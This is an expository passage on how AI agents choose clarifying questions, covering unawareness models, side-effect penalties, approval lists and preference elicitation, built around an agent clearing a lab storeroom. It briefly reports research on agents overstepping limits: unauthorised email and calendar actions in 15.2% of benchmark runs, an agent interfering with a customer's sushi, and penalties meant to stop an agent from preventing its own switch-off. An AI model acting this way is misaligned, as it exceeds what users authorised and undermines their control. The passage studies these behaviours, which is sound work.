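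A *bottleneck state* is a situation that every path to the goal passes through. Tulli and colleagues assume that unstated subgoals are bottlenecks in the user's picture of the task, though perhaps not in the agent's. In the storeroom, transferring the samples may be such a subgoal. If the manager believes that only a technician can move the freezer, and the technician always transfers the samples first, the manager has no reason to ask for this. But an agent with a trolley can move the freezer without transferring the samples.

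The agent starts with its own model of the task, a set of models that the user might have in mind, and a probability that each candidate is a real subgoal. It also needs a user who answers truthfully. The method then has three stages:

1. It finds the bottlenecks in each possible user model and pools them as candidate subgoals.
2. It works out which combinations of candidates the agent can achieve together. If it can achieve them all, it does so and asks nothing.
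3. Otherwise it plans a sequence of questions with the lowest expected cost, beginning with candidates that the agent has no way of achieving.

The result is a plan that achieves every subgoal the user confirms, or proof that no such plan exists. Tulli and colleagues compared their method with an agent that asked about every bottleneck. In three of the four grid worlds with 64 states, their method needed 3.2 questions on average instead of 11.6. In the fourth, it saved no questions. The calculation before the first question took about five minutes, even in worlds this small.

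They also showed 54 people two robots, one that asked a single targeted question and one that asked about every possibility. About 69% preferred the first. However, participants chose the answer that matched the best way of doing the task only 68% of the time, which is some reason to doubt the assumption that users answer correctly. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Tulli and colleagues defend a weaker claim, that people can recognise a subgoal when asked about it, even if they could not have listed all their subgoals beforehand.

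Of these methods, this one comes closest to finding candidates without a list of what people care about, since bottlenecks depend only on how the user thinks the world works. But the candidates it finds depend heavily on the set of possible user models. The paper allows this set to include every model that the agent's states can express. For any state, some model makes every path pass through it, so with the full set every state would become a candidate. Getting a short list requires knowing what users tend to believe. The method would also miss the letters if the manager has forgotten them, because the manager would not think of a forgotten box as an inevitable step.

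### Where the inputs come from

Once an agent has its inputs, these methods determine which question it should ask next and when it should stop. The 2018 algorithm for side effects requires a sorted list of features but no probabilities, while inverse reward design requires a prior over what the designer might want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that inverse reward design cannot be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the designer of the storeroom agent left out frozen samples, the table would have no row for them, and the agent would have no question about them to rank.

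For open-ended jobs, it may be impossible to write down the inputs to the calculation. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) makes this point about agents that question people in fields such as medicine, where nobody can list every possible state of the user and give each a probability. It skips the calculation and trains the agent on records of experts' conversations, on the hypothesis that experts have learned from experience to ask informative questions. A storeroom agent could learn in the same way from people who have spent years moving laboratories. It would learn their sense of what matters, including any blind spots they share.

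A language model can also supply the inputs. Dong and colleagues have the model assign a probability to each possibility and simulate the answers to each question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has it propose the possibilities and the questions as well. In two of Dong and colleagues' four tests, the possibilities came from fixed lists of 100 animals in a guessing game and 15 diseases in a diagnosis task. Nobody can give the agent such a list for the storeroom, so how well it chooses questions depends on which possibilities the model proposes and what probabilities it assigns them.

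An agent cannot tell from the calculation whether those numbers are right. If the true chance that the samples matter is 0.05, an agent that asks has an expected loss of 3, including the loss from asking. An agent that estimates the chance at 0.001 correctly concludes from its own figures that it should not ask, and has an expected loss of 50.

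## Features the agent does not represent

An agent that puts the chance of losing something valuable at 0.001 is wrong about the samples, but evidence can raise its estimate. A label on the freezer door or a remark from a technician might raise it to 0.05, and then the agent would ask. An agent that recorded the freezer as "white metal cabinet, 90 kilograms" has no such estimate. Economists call this *unawareness*, which means having no representation of a possibility, as opposed to being unsure about it.

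*Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014), a survey, describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. A person who faces a risk can list everything relevant that might happen and give each item a probability. Under what economists call ambiguity, the person has the list but struggles with the probabilities. An unaware person's list is incomplete. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a doctor fifty years before the paper who was unaware of the possibility of AIDS. She had never thought that there might be such a disease. A doctor who had heard the word but could not define it would not be unaware in this sense, because she would know that she did not know.

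The expected losses in a value-of-information calculation cover only the possibilities that the agent represents. Suppose the agent considers only whether the white cabinet will go through the door easily or get stuck. Unplugging it causes no loss in either case, so no answer about its contents could change the plan, and the value of asking is zero. In practice the agent would not even calculate this value, because it would first have to think of a question such as "Does anyone need the samples?", which requires the concept of a sample.

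### Why a fixed list of states leaves no room for unawareness

Economists usually model a person's knowledge using a set of *states*, each a complete way the world might be. An *event* is a set of states. For example, "the samples have spoiled" is the set of states in which they have spoiled. In each state the person considers certain states possible, and knows whatever is true in all of them.

In the simplest version, anyone who does not know something knows that they do not know it. This is false of the doctor, so several economists hoped to represent unawareness by dropping that rule. Dekel and colleagues illustrate this with a Sherlock Holmes story. A dog barks at human intruders and a cat howls at dogs, and one night both are silent. Holmes infers that there was no intruder. Watson infers nothing, and still considers a human intruder, a dog and no intruder possible. He does not know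 whether there was a human intruder, and he does not know that he does not know, because in one of the states he considers possible the dog barks and he finds out. This looks like unawareness, but when Dekel and colleagues worked out the consequences, Watson was unaware of the possibility of a human intruder yet aware of being unaware of it, which they call "completely unreasonable".

They then asked whether any model of this type could do better. Write Ω for the set of all states, K(E) for the states in which the agent knows event E, U(E) for those in which it is unaware of E, and ¬ for "all the other states". They require three things of unawareness:

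- *Plausibility*: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). An agent that is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E.
- *KU introspection*: K(U(E)) = ∅. An agent never knows that it is unaware of the specific event E.
- *AU introspection*: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). An agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

A fourth condition, *necessitation*, concerns ordinary knowledge. It is K(Ω) = Ω, which means that the agent always knows whatever is true in every state, such as that the samples either have spoiled or have not. The theorem is that under these four conditions U(E) = ∅ for every event E, so the agent is never unaware of anything. The proof is short:

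1. By AU introspection, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).
2. U(E) is itself an event, so plausibility applies to it and gives U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)).
3. By KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty, so ¬K(U(E)) is the whole of Ω. Steps 1 and 2 therefore give U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω).
4. By necessitation, K(Ω) is Ω, so ¬K(Ω) is empty, and so is U(E).

In the storeroom example, "the agent does not know that it is unaware of the samples" is true in every state, because no agent ever knows that it is unaware of a particular thing. Since the agent knows whatever is true in every state, it knows this too. But that would be knowledge about its own unawareness, which an agent unaware of the samples does not have.

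Dekel and colleagues show that giving up necessitation is not enough if the agent still knows everything that follows from what it knows, because an agent that is unaware of one thing then knows nothing. If they drop both conditions, they can construct an example in which the agent knows some things and is unaware of others. But they also think that an agent that is aware of a statement should at least know obvious truths about it, such as that it implies itself. Once they add this weaker condition, an agent that is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

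They trace the problem to the use of each state as both the economist's and the agent's description of how the world might be. If the agent has never thought of the samples, the states it considers possible should not specify whether the samples are frozen or spoiled, but the economist's states must.

Some theorists dispute how much the theorem shows. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that an agent with any real unawareness violates necessitation, so nobody can use necessitation to refute the model. He proposes a revised condition. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that ordinary states may fail for only one of them. These objections bear on which models economists may use, but they do not give the agent in the storeroom a way to ask about something it has no concept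 of.

The theorem matters for agents because many of them plan with a single fixed set of states. The robot that asked about carpets and boxes could be uncertain only about features on its list, so it did not register that one was missing. The theorem means that an engineer who wants to describe what such a robot overlooks needs a second, longer list that the robot does not have. It does not prove that no machine could notice such a gap.

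### Lists that can differ and grow

All the ways out of the theorem separate the agent's view from the full description. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had already done this in 1988 by attaching to each state a set of statements that the agent is aware of. The agent explicitly knows a statement only if it is in that set and true in every state the agent considers possible. A statement that is true in all those states but missing from the set is known only implicitly. Schipper finds such knowledge hard to interpret, and compares it to Newton saying that he knew the theory of relativity but wasn't aware of it.

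Jing Li's 2009 version comes closest to the subject of asking, because it defines awareness by the questions an agent has in mind. Suppose the questions "Is the room empty?" and "Are the samples still frozen?" fully describe the storeroom. Their yes-or-no answers give four possible states. An agent with only the first question in mind has two states, neither of which includes the samples.

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) extended the idea to several people by using a separate set of states for each level of awareness. In an example from Schipper's survey, the owner of a firm knows that a lawsuit may reduce its value, and a buyer knows that an invention may increase it. The owner knows that the buyer hasn't thought of the lawsuit, and the buyer knows that the owner hasn't thought of the invention. Likewise, a manager can know that the agent has no idea what a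 research freezer is, while the agent cannot know this about itself. A manager who knows this might mention the freezer without being asked, but one who assumes that everybody knows about freezers will not.

These models describe an agent with a gap. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, consider what should happen to its beliefs when someone fills the gap. Ordinary Bayesian learning only rules possibilities out, whereas a discovery adds them. In their model a state assigns an outcome to every available action, so two actions and two outcomes make four states, and the discovery of a third outcome makes nine. Their rule is that the old states keep their relative probabilities:

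old probability of s / old probability of s′ = new probability of s / new probability of s′

Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.8 to the freezer leaving the room without trouble and 0.2 to it getting stuck in the doorway. The manager then mentions that the contents might spoil, which the agent had never considered. If the agent gives this new outcome a probability of 0.1, the other two fall to 0.72 and 0.18. If the new outcome gets 0.5, they fall to 0.4 and 0.1, and in both cases their ratio stays at four to one.

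The rule does not determine whether the new outcome should get 0.1 or 0.5. Karni and Vierø reply that this is no worse than ordinary Bayesian reasoning, which does not determine a person's starting probabilities either. The fixed ratio is also doubtful in this case. If the agent learns that the freezer is full of samples that spoil without power, "leaves without trouble" is no longer possible, and a rule that only reduces its probability will leave that probability too high. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised the model so that a discovery can also rule out states the person had thought possible.

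Karni and Vierø give an example of an unrecognized link between familiar things. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and about yellow fever but did not conceive that one contributed to the other. In the model, such a link is a state that the person can describe but gives zero probability. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so a question about the link has no value to that person. An agent can therefore represent the freezer, the plug and the samples and still not ask, if it is certain that samples keep without power.

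All this applies only after somebody has mentioned the missing possibility, so it can save this freezer if the manager speaks up in time. Otherwise it can save only the next one.

### Suspecting that something is missing

KU introspection rules out knowing that one is unaware of some specific thing, but people can still believe that there is something they haven't thought of, and most have good reason to. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) represents this belief with an extra outcome that means "none of the above". In its example, each of two medicines can succeed, fail, or have long-term side effects that nobody can describe yet. This again gives nine states, but only four are fully describable.

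The decision maker gives the undescribed outcome a probability and also a utility, which expresses fear or excitement about the unknown. One who expects surprises and fears them will be more careful. A discovery can lead people to expect more surprises or fewer. Karni and Vierø observe that explorers who mapped unknown regions of the Earth left fewer to find, while the discovery of the structure of DNA opened up new questions and made people's ignorance seem larger. An agent that has thawed somebody's samples could conclude that it now knows the one thing to look out for, or that storerooms are full of things it does not understand.

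This gives the agent a reason to ask something. With the earlier figures for the freezer, a 0.01 chance of an unknown loss of 1,000 gives unplugging it an expected loss of 10, and an answer that revealed the danger would be worth 9.8, which exceeds the question's cost of 2. But the agent does not know which question would get that answer. It assigns the same unspecified risk to the sixty boxes, the shelves and the light fittings, so "none of the above" does not single out the freezer. The agent could ask the manager whether it has missed anything, but whether such open-ended questions can make up for the features it does not represent is a separate matter.

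### Meno's puzzle

Plato's *Meno* contains an old version of this difficulty. Meno claims that nobody can enquire into what he knows, because he has no need to, or into what he does not know, because "he does not know the very subject about which he is to enquire". Petrie's *The Dilemma of Enquiry and Learning* (1981) treats this problem as the basic question for any theory of education.

The second half of Meno's puzzle treats being unsure and being unaware as the same thing. An agent can know that a freezer is running and that people use freezers to preserve things, without knowing whether anyone still needs what is inside. It can ask, because it knows enough to identify the question and still needs the answer. An agent that has recorded only a white cabinet cannot ask this, so Meno's claim is true of that agent. If so, people should ask the most questions when they know a moderate amount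 about a subject, and few when they know almost nothing or almost everything.

Miyake and Norman (1978) tested this prediction in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough*. The idea came from a research seminar on computer techniques that was meant for beginners. The beginners asked few questions, and the more expert programmers came to dominate the discussion. Norman later wrote that Miyake had the idea and did the work.

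Sixty students who knew nothing about computers or text editors took part in the experiment. Half of them first spent 25 to 50 minutes learning three commands of a simple editor. All sixty then studied another editor, NED, from a manual of thirty short steps on cards. Within each half, some students had an easy manual that started from concrete examples, and an equal number had a hard one that started from abstract concepts. The students said aloud every question that came to mind, and the experimenter never answered. Before this, each student had also read a deliberately obscure explanation of an African board game, to measure how readily that person asked questions about something new.

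The table gives the average number of different concepts the students asked about. The score in brackets is adjusted for how many questions each student had asked about the board game.

| | Easy manual | Hard manual |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 15.1 (2.1) | 12.5 (1.1) |
| Trained students | 5.9 (0.8) | 15.3 (1.8) |

Novices asked more questions than trained students about the easy manual and fewer about the hard one, as Miyake and Norman had predicted. The researchers concluded that knowing too little hinders asking questions as much as knowing too much. Less than an hour of training was enough to produce these differences.

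The effect on the hard manual is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the raw counts, the novices asked only about three fewer questions than the trained students. The gap widens after the adjustment, partly because the novices who got the hard manual happened to ask the most questions about the board game. The study also counted questions but did not assess whether they were the right ones.

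The students had a great advantage over the agent because they could see the unfamiliar material in the manual. A novice could ask "What does NED stand for?" because the word was on the card. The manager's request contains no unfamiliar word that would prompt the agent to ask about the freezer.

### What gives a gap away

Researchers who teach robots have looked to people's behaviour, instead of text, for signs that a robot's list of features is incomplete or that nobody has taught it some feature properly.

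In 2018 and 2020, Andreea Bobu and several co-authors published work on robots whose lists of features are incomplete. Robots that learn from people typically assume that a person acts more or less rationally, given how much the person cares about each feature on the robot's list. From what the person does, the robot can estimate the importance of each feature and a single number for how rationally the person acts. Suppose a robot that carries coffee represents only the angle and height of the cup, and someone keeps pushing its arm away from a laptop. The pushes improve neither the angle nor the height, so the robot estimates that the person is acting almost at random. The person may be clumsy, or may be responding to a feature the robot does not represent. In the second case, the robot still has to find out what the feature is. In 2022 Bobu and others published a way for robots to learn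 new features, so that designers don't have to write them all by hand.

Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), a method from 2026, looks for features that are on the list but poorly taught. Merker, Walker and Bobu, in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, start from a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes the laptop at a different distance each time. The robot cannot tell from this whether the person does not care about the laptop or was too busy to attend to it. They express the problem with the following model of how people choose which path to demonstrate:

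P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(path))

Here φᵢ measures feature i along the path, such as the distance to the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how consistently the person attended to it. If βᵢ is zero for the laptop, its term disappears whatever θᵢ is. The demonstrations then look the same whether or not the person would mind coffee on the laptop.

What gives the gap away is variation. A feature that people control carefully differs little from one demonstration to the next, and a neglected feature differs a lot. ASQ works as follows:

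1. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. It compares this with simulations in which a robot either pursued that feature or ignored it, since a large variation for one feature may be normal for another.
3. It picks the set of features that the person most probably neglected.
4. It names them to the person ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.
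5. It learns from both sets, giving each feature more weight in the demonstrations where the person was attending to it.

Merker and colleagues first tried this with a simulated arm and simulated people. Each person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five more demonstrations. A robot using ASQ generally learned what the person wanted faster than one that asked about features at random. The advantage varied, and it was small when the neglected feature was height above the table, because paths that did well on the other features tended to do well on height too.

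They then had twelve people guide a real robot arm by hand. The robot asked for more demonstrations with no explanation, after showing what it had learned so far, or after naming the neglected feature. Only naming the feature improved what the robot learned. The gain was small, and much of it came from the fifth step. When Merker and colleagues weighted the demonstrations in the same way under all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Naming the feature directed people's attention, since those who had only watched the robot often misjudged what it had failed to learn. But the experimenters made sure that the robot always named the right feature, so the study with people did not test whether the robot could identify that feature itself.

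Asking about every feature that varies would also produce many useless questions, because people let irrelevant features vary too. For example, the coffee cup passes the apple and the fork at many different distances. When Merker and colleagues added four such objects to the simulation, they used a language model, GPT-5.2, to select the features that a typical person would consider necessary for doing the task safely and well, and ASQ ignored the rest. The statistics identify the features the person neglected, and the language model's knowledge of human concerns is needed to decide which of those to ask about.

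A storeroom agent could use the same signal if it had watched people clear ten laboratories and recorded how long each freezer stood without power. If the times ranged from five minutes to a day, the agent would have a reason to ask how long is acceptable. It would probably miss a feature that never varied. Merker and colleagues mention features that stay constant during teaching as one cause of the problem, but their method treats low variation as a sign that the person was paying attention.

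### When nothing gives the gap away

ASQ assumes that somebody has already listed the candidate features. An agent that has never encountered a research freezer does not represent time without power, so it cannot measure how that time varies. It also cannot learn the feature from the manager, who has not demonstrated anything and is not there to push the agent's arm away from the plug.

Agents can also notice a gap when a prediction fails. A robot that wrongly believes the spoon is still in the cupboard will discover its mistake when it next looks there. The agent with the white cabinet correctly predicts that the cabinet will go quiet when unplugged, roll on a trolley and fit through the door. But it makes no prediction about the tubes warming up inside, so no prediction fails, and it learns of the problem only when the researcher complains.

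Partial knowledge changes this. An agent that has met only kitchen freezers would expect the contents to spoil, though it might assume they were worth no more than some frozen peas and decide not to ask. It would be wrong about the stakes, but it would have an estimate it could correct when it read the label "patient samples 2009". Even an agent that knew nothing about freezers might record that the display on the door reads minus 80 without knowing why. It could then ask why the cabinet is so cold, much as a novice could ask what NED stands for. To do so, it would need a place in its records for the reading and would have to treat unexplained readings as worth asking about, though many of the boxes probably have unexplained numbers on them as well.

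## Raising questions without judging what people care about

An agent that has recorded the freezer as a white metal cabinet still knows that it plans to pull out a plug and wheel the cabinet into the yard. A simple rule could make it ask first whenever an action is hard to undo, has large effects or appears on a list of risky actions. Alternatively, the agent could rely on the manager to notice what matters, for example by asking whether anything in the room needs special care. If either approach worked, an agent could choose its questions well with very little grasp of human concerns.

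### Effects that nobody can undo

Researchers first worked out rules of this kind for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. They wanted to discourage side effects and not to prompt questions, but the same measures could do either job. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, relate side effects to the frame problem, since a designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room must also deal with everything the robot should leave alone. A flat ban on irreversible actions would go too far, because a robot cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. They therefore subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

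total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The term d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline state, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds a robot saves by walking through a vase, but not the reward for making the omelette.

The simplest d checks whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. Any irreversible act then earns the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next ninety-nine. *Relative reachability* counts lost possibilities instead:

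d = (1 / |S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

S is the set of all states, the sum runs over every state s, and R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can reach s from x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach s at all and 0 if it cannot. The penalty is then the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

The choice of baseline matters too. If the agent compares the storeroom with how it looked on Monday, a researcher who uses up a sample causes an irreversible change, which the agent has a reason to prevent. Krakovna and colleagues saw this behaviour in a simulated restaurant, where the agent took sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it. If the agent instead compares the room with how it would look had the agent done nothing all week, it has a reason to clear the room, collect its reward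 and carry the boxes back in. The baseline that worked best compared each action with doing nothing at that step, so that the agent was penalized for each change only once.

Unplugging a freezer is a hard case for this baseline, because for the first few minutes the agent can put everything right by plugging it back in. Krakovna and colleagues handle delayed effects by assuming that the agent does nothing further and comparing the future after the action with the future without it. If the freezer stays unplugged, the samples spoil, so the agent is penalized as soon as it pulls the plug. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that this ignores what the agent intends to do next, so an agent considering a jump cannot plan for its landing. In the storeroom, unplugging the freezer for five minutes to move it to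 another socket would count the same as leaving it in the yard without power for a week. A rule based on this measure would make the agent ask about both.

### Why dust can cost more than samples

Suppose the agent represents whether the samples in the storeroom are frozen or spoiled, and whether the dust there is undisturbed or disturbed. That makes four states, all of which the agent can reach at the start. Once the samples have spoiled, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. Disturbing the dust also leaves only two reachable states, so the penalty is the same. Nobody can put dust back exactly as it was, so a trigger for irreversible effects does not distinguish disturbed dust from spoiled samples.

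A more detailed description makes the problem worse. If the agent represents the dust on ten patches of floor separately, there are 2,048 states. Sweeping the first patch makes half of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. After all ten patches are swept, only two states remain reachable, and spoiling the samples removes one more, for a penalty of 1/2,048, or about 0.0005. If the agent had spoiled the samples before sweeping, the penalty would have been 0.5.

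The designer can repair this by leaving the dust out of the description, so that sweeping is not penalised. As with Fodor's fridgeons, how much an action changes depends on the choice of predicates. The designer could also weight the states. Krakovna and colleagues point out that people often value being able to reach some states much more than others, and suggest learning such weights from human feedback. Both repairs reintroduce the judgement about what matters that the rule was supposed to avoid.

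Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, seem to avoid this by counting goals instead of states. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of extra goals that it does not pursue, and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

reward(s, a) = task reward(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, do nothing)

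Here Qᵢ(s, a) is how much reward the agent could collect on extra goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Dividing by the second sum makes the penalty independent of the scale of the goals, and λ plays the same role as β did before. Damage to expensive factory equipment, for example, makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one that the designer should have specified. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid it even though nobody mentioned the equipment. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, because otherwise an agent could stop people from switching it off without being penalized.

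Surprisingly, the extra goals could be random. Each assigned arbitrary values to the states of a small grid world, without any information about what the designer wanted, and five were enough to prevent side effects. An agent that also had a perfect model of its world behaved well in all five test worlds, where the possible side effects included wedging a crate in a corner and bumping into a person.

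But those worlds contained little besides the one thing that could go wrong, and the researchers had put it there because it mattered. In a storeroom, a random goal is as likely to depend on the dust as on the samples. Turner and colleagues speculate that an agent with an incomplete view of its surroundings would need only a few extra goals somewhat related to its task, and they imagine one that has learned to handle vases, clean and make widgets. If the storeroom agent's extra goals were jobs that laboratory staff assign, such as testing a tube from 2009, thawing the samples would carry a large penalty and sweeping would carry almost none. The understanding of what people care about would then come from whoever chose the jobs.

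### Later work and coarse weights

Lindner and colleagues reached much the same conclusion after reviewing these methods. In their example, an AI system runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases, so it may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Raising the penalty does not help, because the system eventually stops the plant without ever preferring the harmless reaction. They note that the value functions in attainable utility preservation could express which effects are bad, but nobody knows how to specify them well enough.

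They also describe a problem that better prediction makes worse. Small actions can have large and unpredictable consequences, so an agent with a very good model of physics will predict that even walking around changes the weather. If it is penalized for all such differences, it will do nothing. An agent that asks about large effects would likewise ask about everything. Reducing the penalty lets the agent act, but may also allow the changes that matter.

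A more recent version, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), replaces the goals with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's weight, λ, as the agent works. This gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Designers no longer have to find λ by trial and error, but somebody must still decide which outcomes are undesirable.

For an agent that can ask, the most useful suggestion in Lindner and colleagues' review is that a high penalty could be a signal to seek feedback from the designer, instead of something the agent accepts before carrying on. The weights would then only have to be good enough to trigger a question, which is much easier. In the earlier freezer example, where there is a 0.05 chance that the samples matter, the agent should ask if the loss would be above 60. A designer who valued the samples at 100 instead of 1,000 would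 be wrong by a factor of ten, but the agent would still ask the manager.

Three rough grades might therefore be enough for many storerooms: no weight for dust, noise and marks on walls, a moderate weight for goods that money can replace, and a high weight for irreplaceable things. The designer can set these in advance, so the agent need not work them out. But the grades already describe, roughly, what people care about and how much is at stake, which is the knowledge that asking requires. The agent must also be able to tell which grade an object belongs to. A box recorded as "paper, 12 kilograms" would get the moderate weight whatever it held, and the order of the boxes would get no weight.

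### Lists of actions that need approval

A fixed list is the crudest kind of trigger. It works best in software, where deleting a file, making a payment and publishing a page are separate commands that a program can intercept. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions two guards that work outside the model. Progent gives each command only the permissions it needs, and POLAR blocks commands whose effects are hard to reverse. A list that included deletion would have stopped the assistant that cleaned up a desktop by deleting the files, and this would not have required checking what was in them.

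Physical work is harder to divide into distinct kinds of action. Lifting a box onto a trolley is the same action whether the box holds letters or invoices. The rule "ask before recycling anything" would cover the letters, but the agent would also have to ask about every other box that is going to recycling.

Office software poses a similar difficulty, because the same command can be harmless or harmful depending on its target. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent took an unauthorised action, such as changing the wrong item or contacting someone the user had not intended. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with an ambiguous instruction and averaged 8.4% across the other kinds of trap. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change.

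Requiring approval for every outgoing email would catch a wrong recipient if the user read the address, but it would also delay every correct email. The agent needs to ask only when it cannot tell which of two people the user meant. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, none of the trained models learned to ask when the contact in a test task was ambiguous.

### What the room shows about the people who use it

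How people have left the room may show what the manager cares about. Rohin Shah, who disagreed with Armstrong about how much a safe AI must know, explored this idea with Krasheninnikov and other colleagues in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). They argue that people easily forget to mention preferences that their surroundings already satisfy, and that those surroundings are evidence of the preferences. In their example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. The robot sees that the vase is intact in a room where Alice has been walking about, and infers that she took care not to break it.

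Their algorithm scores each possible set of concerns by simulating the past:

P(room as found | concerns) = Σ P(past | concerns), summed over every past that ends in this room

It then picks the concerns that would make the room most likely to end up as it was found, and adds them to the reward for the task. It assumes that people choose almost at random when their options are about equally good, and nearly always take the best option when it is much better than the others.

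Suppose there would be only a 0.1 chance of finding the freezer still running after ten years if nobody cared about the samples, because somebody would have turned it off or let it break down. If people did care, the chance would be 0.9. An agent that starts with a 0.001 chance that the samples matter would raise its estimate to about 0.009 on finding the freezer running. Asking becomes worthwhile at about 0.002, so the agent now has reason to ask. These figures are invented, but the agent doesn't need a weight for frozen samples to reason this way, as long as it knows that freezers do not stay on for ten years by themselves.

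Dust settles by itself, so the agent would expect to find it whatever people wanted. The agent can therefore use the state of the room to tell the dust from the samples, which it could not do from irreversibility alone. The room can also reveal a private concern, such as a wish to keep boxes in date order. Sixty boxes hardly ever end up that way by accident, so an agent that noticed the order could infer that somebody wanted it and ask whether to preserve it.

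Shah and colleagues tested the idea in five small grid worlds. In one, a toy train runs on batteries, Alice has already used one of two, and she asks the robot only to go to a door. An agent that penalised lost possibilities would not use the remaining battery, so the train stopped. The new algorithm inferred from the missing battery and the moving train that Alice wanted the train to run, and the robot put the battery in. In another world, the algorithm failed to protect a vase that was far from any route Alice would have taken, because the intact vase was no evidence of how careful she had been. When the researchers did not tell the robot where Alice had started, it considered more routes and spared the vase.

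The letters are like that distant vase. A box at the back of a storeroom survives for years whether people treasure it or have forgotten it, and the invoices next to it have survived just as long. The inference also depends on knowing what people would otherwise have done. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of an untrodden carpet on a route to a goal, where a robot can infer that people avoid walking on the carpet. An agent that wrongly believed people had a reason to go behind a shelf could infer the same about untrodden dust there.

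Shah and colleagues call their assumptions unrealistic, since the robot knew exactly how its world worked and a person wrote its list of features by hand. An agent without a feature for date order would learn nothing from seeing the boxes in date order. The method also finds only concerns that people have acted on. It would miss their wish for oxygen in the air, because they did not put it there.

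The manager's request to move boxes also conflicts with the state of the storeroom. Somebody put all sixty boxes there, which is evidence against moving any of them. Shah and colleagues add the two rewards together and adjust the balance between them, but they suggest that a robot might do better to tell Alice about such conflicts and ask. An agent that did this would ask first about the things people had taken the most trouble to maintain, so the running freezer would be near the top of its list.

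### Open questions

The other family of proposals relies on the principal's knowledge. An agent with no concept of a sample can still ask, "Is there anything here I should be careful of?", and the question covers the whole room. On the earlier figures for an unknown danger, the question would be worth 4.9, more than twice its cost, even if the manager remembered the freezer only half the time. It would be worth asking as long as the manager remembered at least about one time in five.

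People may well remember too little, though. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) compared asking people to write down everything they want with having a language model interview them, an approach called *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE. Each of 388 participants had five minutes to convey their preferences about one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Some wrote a description. GPT-4 interviewed others, either inventing examples for them to judge or asking yes-or-no or open-ended questions. In the articles group, some people labelled existing articles instead. Each person then judged a set of test cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict those judgements from what the person had written or said.

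Open-ended interviews predicted people's judgements better than written descriptions for articles and email addresses, and about as well for stealing bread. Participants found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less so. They also said the interviews raised considerations they had not anticipated, more often for stealing bread and email addresses than for articles. When the newer GPT-4o made the predictions from the same interviews, open-ended questions still did better than written descriptions for articles but did worse for email addresses.

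The people who wrote descriptions overestimated how complete their descriptions were. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their coverage of the important issues at 5.3 for articles and 5.4 for bread. After they saw the test cases, the ratings fell to 3.9 and 4.8. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. A manager asked to mention anything important may similarly not think of the freezer until it is in the yard.

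The interviews helped people remember because GPT-4 could suggest things they might care about. It had a short description of the subject and instructions to find an informative question, and it had learned a great deal about articles, theft and email in training. One example question in its instructions asked whether it is ethical to steal bread if you are starving and the bread would otherwise go to waste, which leads someone who has not considered waste to consider it. The GATE results therefore support interviews by a model with a rough idea of what people might care about, but are much weaker evidence about an agent without one.

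A poorly chosen line of questioning can also waste the interview. Li, Tamkin and colleagues tried the open model Mixtral, which performed about as well as GPT-4 overall but tended to stay on one topic. After one participant mentioned a love of post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral's questions were about emergency shelters, food storage and water purification for more than ten turns. When the participant finally asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral's next question was whether running could help in an emergency.

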